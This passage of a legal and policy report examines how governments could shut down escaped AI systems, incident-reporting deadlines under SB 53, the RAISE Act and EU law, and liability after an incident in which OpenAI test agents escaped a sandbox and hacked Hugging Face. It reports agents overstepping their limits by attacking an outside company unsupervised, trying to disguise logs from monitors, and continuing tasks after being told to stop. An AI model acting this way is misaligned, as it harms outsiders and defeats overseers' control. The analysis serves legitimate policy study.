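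Governments could order a company to act or try to cut the electricity to its AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped system's power quickly. According to the paper, a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and cutting power from the grid is a weak last resort.

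| Step | Who has to act | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the accounts and machines in use | Cloud companies | Legitimate users may lose service | Finding every copy |
| Order the operator to shut down its machines | A court | Other work on those machines stops | Uncertain law and delay |
| Cut power from the grid | Officials and the electricity company | Unrelated services may fail | Backup power at the site |

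Cutting a data centre's grid power might not shut it down. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials would therefore also need someone at the site to turn off the backup, and an operator willing to do that could probably shut down the right machines without a power cut.

The damage from a power cut would depend on what else the data centre was running. If an escaped system occupied 200 of a building's 10,000 servers, officials who cut all the power would also stop 9,800 unrelated servers, some of which might serve hospitals or emergency lines. A cloud company that knew which 200 to suspend could avoid that damage. If it was unsure, it would have to weigh the harm of suspending too many against the risk of leaving a copy running.

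The Fable 5 order shows that the US government can sometimes get a model shut down within hours. But in that case Anthropic obeyed and controlled the computers through which customers reached the model. A similar order would accomplish much less if the developer had already lost control of the model or if the company hosting a copy refused to cooperate.

Two proposals in Congress would require a way to stop dangerous AI systems. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September includes an "emergency button". A switch would help with systems the developer still controls, but it might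 not reach a copy on another company's machines.

Someone must also be responsible for deciding when to use the switch. A supplier may want to stop an agent that its customer relies on to run a factory, while the customer may want to keep it running until a safe manual process is ready. Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and give too little attention to how to do it. Both questions need answers before an emergency, because an order to stop a system can't be carried out without a working mechanism, and two parties with access to that mechanism may disagree about when to use it.

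Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". He recommends that organisations control their own agents and block attacks from everyone else's. This is more achievable, but each organisation would have to defend itself alone against a system that may be attacking thousands of others.

These plans for an escaped system are largely untested, but companies can test shutdown on the agents they run now. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills" before agents receive access to important systems. The operator tells a group of agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The operator can't rely on an agent's reply that it has stopped, because its tools may still work. The drill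 should involve agents working together, since one may continue a task that another has been told to abandon. Drills interrupt some work, but from a failed one the operator would learn which permissions remained active while the developer could still cancel them.

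## Reporting deadlines and liability in law

The US government's ten practices are voluntary, but some laws already require companies to report certain failures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of the most powerful models, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products such as robot vacuums. In the United States, companies that make or run driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order.

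None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. They also include few rules on compensation, so a victim has to rely on older laws about contracts, negligence and defective products.

### Who must report, and how fast

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
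| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours | 11 September 2026 |
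| NHTSA's order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others | June 2021; these deadlines from 16 June 2025 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If an incident with such a model poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, its developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to report, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the law sets no fine for them.

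New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the act, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California requires the same four items, and a company could meet either state's requirement in a few sentences.

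The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful whether these duties cover an attack by an unreleased model.

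Reporting deadlines that start at discovery do not make companies detect incidents sooner. OpenAI had recorded the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Under a 15-day rule like the one in California's SB 53, it would have had until 27 August to report, and its email of 10 September would have been two weeks late. But SB 53 requires companies to report to the state, not to the victim, so even a report made on time might have left Services Australia uninformed.

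The Cyber Resilience Act is better for users in this respect because it also requires manufacturers to tell those affected by an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. Takeovers like those of the Ecovacs vacuums would probably qualify if they happened in the EU today. The Shark flaw might not, since a researcher found it and nobody is known to have used it against owners. The duty to report starts when someone exploits a weakness, which may be long after the company learns of it.

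NHTSA's order now gives companies more time to report a crash than it did in 2023, when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian and the company had to send a first report within a day. The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require a company to report a fleet that stops and blocks an ambulance unless something hits a car.

### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two lawyers applied the list to the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), treating OpenAI's models as frontier models. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, and some facts that emerged later strengthen the case for reporting.

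| What the law requires | What is known | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| 2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | No known loss approaches the required scale | No |
| 3. Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| 4a. Deception of the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring | Agents tried to disguise their logs | Probably |
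| 4b. Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | The agents were taking a hacking test | Probably |
| 4c. In a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked an outside company unsupervised | Uncertain |

The OpenAI incident does not qualify as the second kind only because of its scale. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

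The fourth kind requires no harm, but all three of its conditions must hold. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI reported in August that many agents had tried to disguise their logs. It could still argue that the agents never defeated its monitoring, because it saw no effect on the logs its monitors read. The law refers to deceptive techniques used "to subvert" monitoring, wording that could cover a failed attempt, but no court has interpreted it.

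People disagree about whether SB 53 exempts the attack because it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better, because the law exempts tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, while ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI did not intend its agents to deceive it or attack another company.

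The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack fell too far short of mass injury or enormous damage, because it hurt nobody and cost relatively little. A prosecutor could reply that about 700 agents cooperated in an unsupervised attack on a real company, which is the kind of conduct the law links to catastrophe. The law sets no method for measuring an increase in risk and no baseline to compare it with.

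State officials have taken the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. If a court disagreed, the report would have been due about 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

The three conditions also create a practical problem, because a company may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether an agent was deceptive or what the incident implies about future risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that a reporting law is supposed to produce such information, so it should not require the company to have it before reporting.

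### Whether anyone has filed a report

No company is known to have said publicly that it filed a critical safety incident report in California. KQED noted that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but that communication may not have included a formal report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

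SB 53 exempts these incident reports from public records requests, so the absence of public reports is only weak evidence that no company has filed one. The state must publish its first summary from January 2027, but it won't name companies. If that summary lists no reported incidents, readers won't know whether none happened or companies thought theirs fell below the reporting threshold.

Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary could mention a dangerous test that does not qualify as an incident. The summaries are confidential too, and the law does not specify how thorough the assessments must be.

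### Plans to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that sends a false murder tip through a public form, as Anthropic's did, because that agent bypasses no security and reads nothing confidential.

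In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked for advice on outside evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and a way to shut systems down in an emergency. On 18 November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

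Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made it. But SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, whereas METR and Redwood Research could examine the attack only because OpenAI invited them, and within limits OpenAI set.

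Arnold and Llerena want a lower reporting threshold and lighter paperwork. A developer would send a simple notice while still containing the incident, and a full report afterwards. This would answer the objection that early reporting distracts the people doing the repair. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to revise the list of reportable incidents. An agency would need enough skilled staff to read the reports it received.

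### Claims by customers

A customer usually claims first under its contract. Software suppliers often cap their liability, for example at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under that cap, a business that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, even if a faulty update cost it $1 million in sales. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap, or a promise that the supplier will pay if someone else sues the customer over the fault. Consumers usually have to accept the standard terms, although the law may override some of them.

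These terms generally bind only the people who agreed to them. Services Australia never agreed to limit what OpenAI might owe it for a break-in, but it also has no contract with OpenAI to sue under. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because OpenAI was its customer. If the terms of OpenAI's account prohibited unauthorised access, Hugging Face might be able to sue for breach of contract as well as negligence.

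Contracts can also shift the cost from one supplier to another. Irregular ran the faulty tests in which models from four developers reached the internet, so each developer might try to recover from Irregular whatever it had to pay a victim. Whether it could would depend on their agreements, which are not public. Irregular is also small and may be unable to pay for several large breaches.

### What a victim who is not a customer must prove

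An outsider who is harmed would most likely sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Whether the harm was foreseeable affects several of these points. Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to escape and carry out a complex attack. In a lawsuit filed in November, California argued that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June support California's argument. OpenAI only needed to predict that agents already online without permission might attack someone, not which company they would attack.

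A victim would also need the developer's internal records to prove what its staff knew. OpenAI published much of this information voluntarily in August, so Hugging Face would start with far more evidence than most victims. Someone harmed by a less open company might have to sue before learning whether they had a good case.

Causation is simpler in a control incident than in a compromise. When intruders stole tokens from Drift, Salesloft could blame them for the theft, and its clients would have to show that better security would have prevented it. OpenAI has no intruder to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but it could argue that Hugging Face was partly responsible. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes two flaws in Hugging Face's software for processing datasets. One exposed passwords and keys, and the other let the agents run their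 own code. In many American states, a court that found a victim 20% at fault for a $1 million loss would award $800,000.

The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim may be the type of loss. American courts often refuse damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money, without any injury or damage to property. This rule does not affect a pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi, but it might prevent a company from recovering the cost of checking its servers for two weeks and replacing credentials after an AI agent breaks in. Courts may disagree about whether altered or deleted data counts as damaged property.

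### Defective products and the new EU rules

Under strict product liability, a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This standard suits physical products such as cars and robots. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone counts as a product, and a company can argue that an online chatbot is a service.

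The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs in the cloud. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a robot vacuum sold in 2024 remains under the older rules even if someone hijacks it in 2027. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the product is sold if the cause is an update it sent or a security update it failed to provide. It cannot exclude this liability by contract.

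The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

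Under the directive, if a weakness in a robot lets a stranger take control and injure its owner, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the owner by blaming the stranger. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not a loss of privacy by itself. It would therefore help someone hurt by a humanoid robot far more than it would help most of the people in the Ecovacs cases. An owner whose living room strangers watched for a month may have no claim under it.

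Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help Hugging Face or a government agency. It also covers only products supplied commercially. A research model that never left OpenAI's test environment was not on the market, which would also make an American product liability claim difficult. The companies that suffered the best-documented break-ins of 2026 would therefore have to prove fault or find another legal basis.

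### California's case and the other inquiries

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, arguing that the company misled people about its safeguards and exposed the public to dangerous tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a community. Neither claim requires the state to show that the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53, which preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

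According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time the state sued. It notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The figure could include minor episodes that harmed nobody. The difference between the two figures would matter more if the undisclosed incidents affected outsiders who still do not know about them.

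The complaint also describes the incident of 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. It alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours before reviewers stopped it. If so, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute limit within a month of announcing it.

At least one of the state's claims needs checking. The state asserts in its complaint that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI said in its August report that an internal alert led its responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

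OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The attorney general's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The similar incidents at other developers would not excuse OpenAI if its own precautions were inadequate.

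California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total. Counting each misled customer separately could make the total much larger. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

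At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press, alleging that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). The alleged failure in that case concerns a user's conduct rather than a fault in the model, and a duty to report users would raise serious privacy questions.

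In September 2026 an official confirmed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies. The agency polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could ask, as California does, whether the companies' statements about safety were true. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

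### Whether liability should be stricter

The main argument for stricter liability is that developers, unlike outsiders, control the danger. California argues in its complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from companies' "unsafe experiments". Hugging Face, for example, had no control over whether OpenAI ran its monitors. If a developer had to pay for every break-in by its agents, regardless of fault, it would have a direct financial reason to buy better monitoring. The victim also would not need to work out what decisions were made inside another company.

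California's legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The remaining fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer might save money by not reporting if it expected a report to cost it more than $1 million in lost business and thought the state would never find out.

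Liability could discourage companies from looking for their own failures. By searching old records, OpenAI and Anthropic found several break-ins that the victims might never have discovered. California is now using OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents against the company. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but does not bar the state from using them in court. Arnold and Llerena warn that a badly designed duty can lead companies to skip risk assessments or do them less rigorously. They suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous, aggregated form.

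Companies may also respond to legal requirements by promising less. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. Fear of such accusations gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, unless the law also sets minimum standards.

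Strict liability could also favour the largest developers, since a small one might not be able to afford insurance against a rare but enormous loss. Some risky tests are useful, because governments and customers need to know before a model's release how well it can hack. By making these tests more expensive, strict liability could lead developers to run fewer of them.

OpenAI's leaders have argued for sharing the work of protection more widely. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compared AI safety with car safety, which improved through better roads and seat belt laws as well as better engineering. Organisations should fix weak websites, but drivers still pay for the damage they cause, and a developer testing an agent is better able than a stranger to prevent harm.

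Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for outsiders harmed by an agent nobody instructed than for business customers, who can negotiate terms and choose how much access to give the product. Legislators could reduce the incentive to hide failures by lowering fines for companies that report promptly, without changing victims' compensation. They could also set penalties for concealment much higher than the cost of the original accident. In the Cruise case, the known penalties for withholding information were far smaller than the reported settlement with the injured woman.
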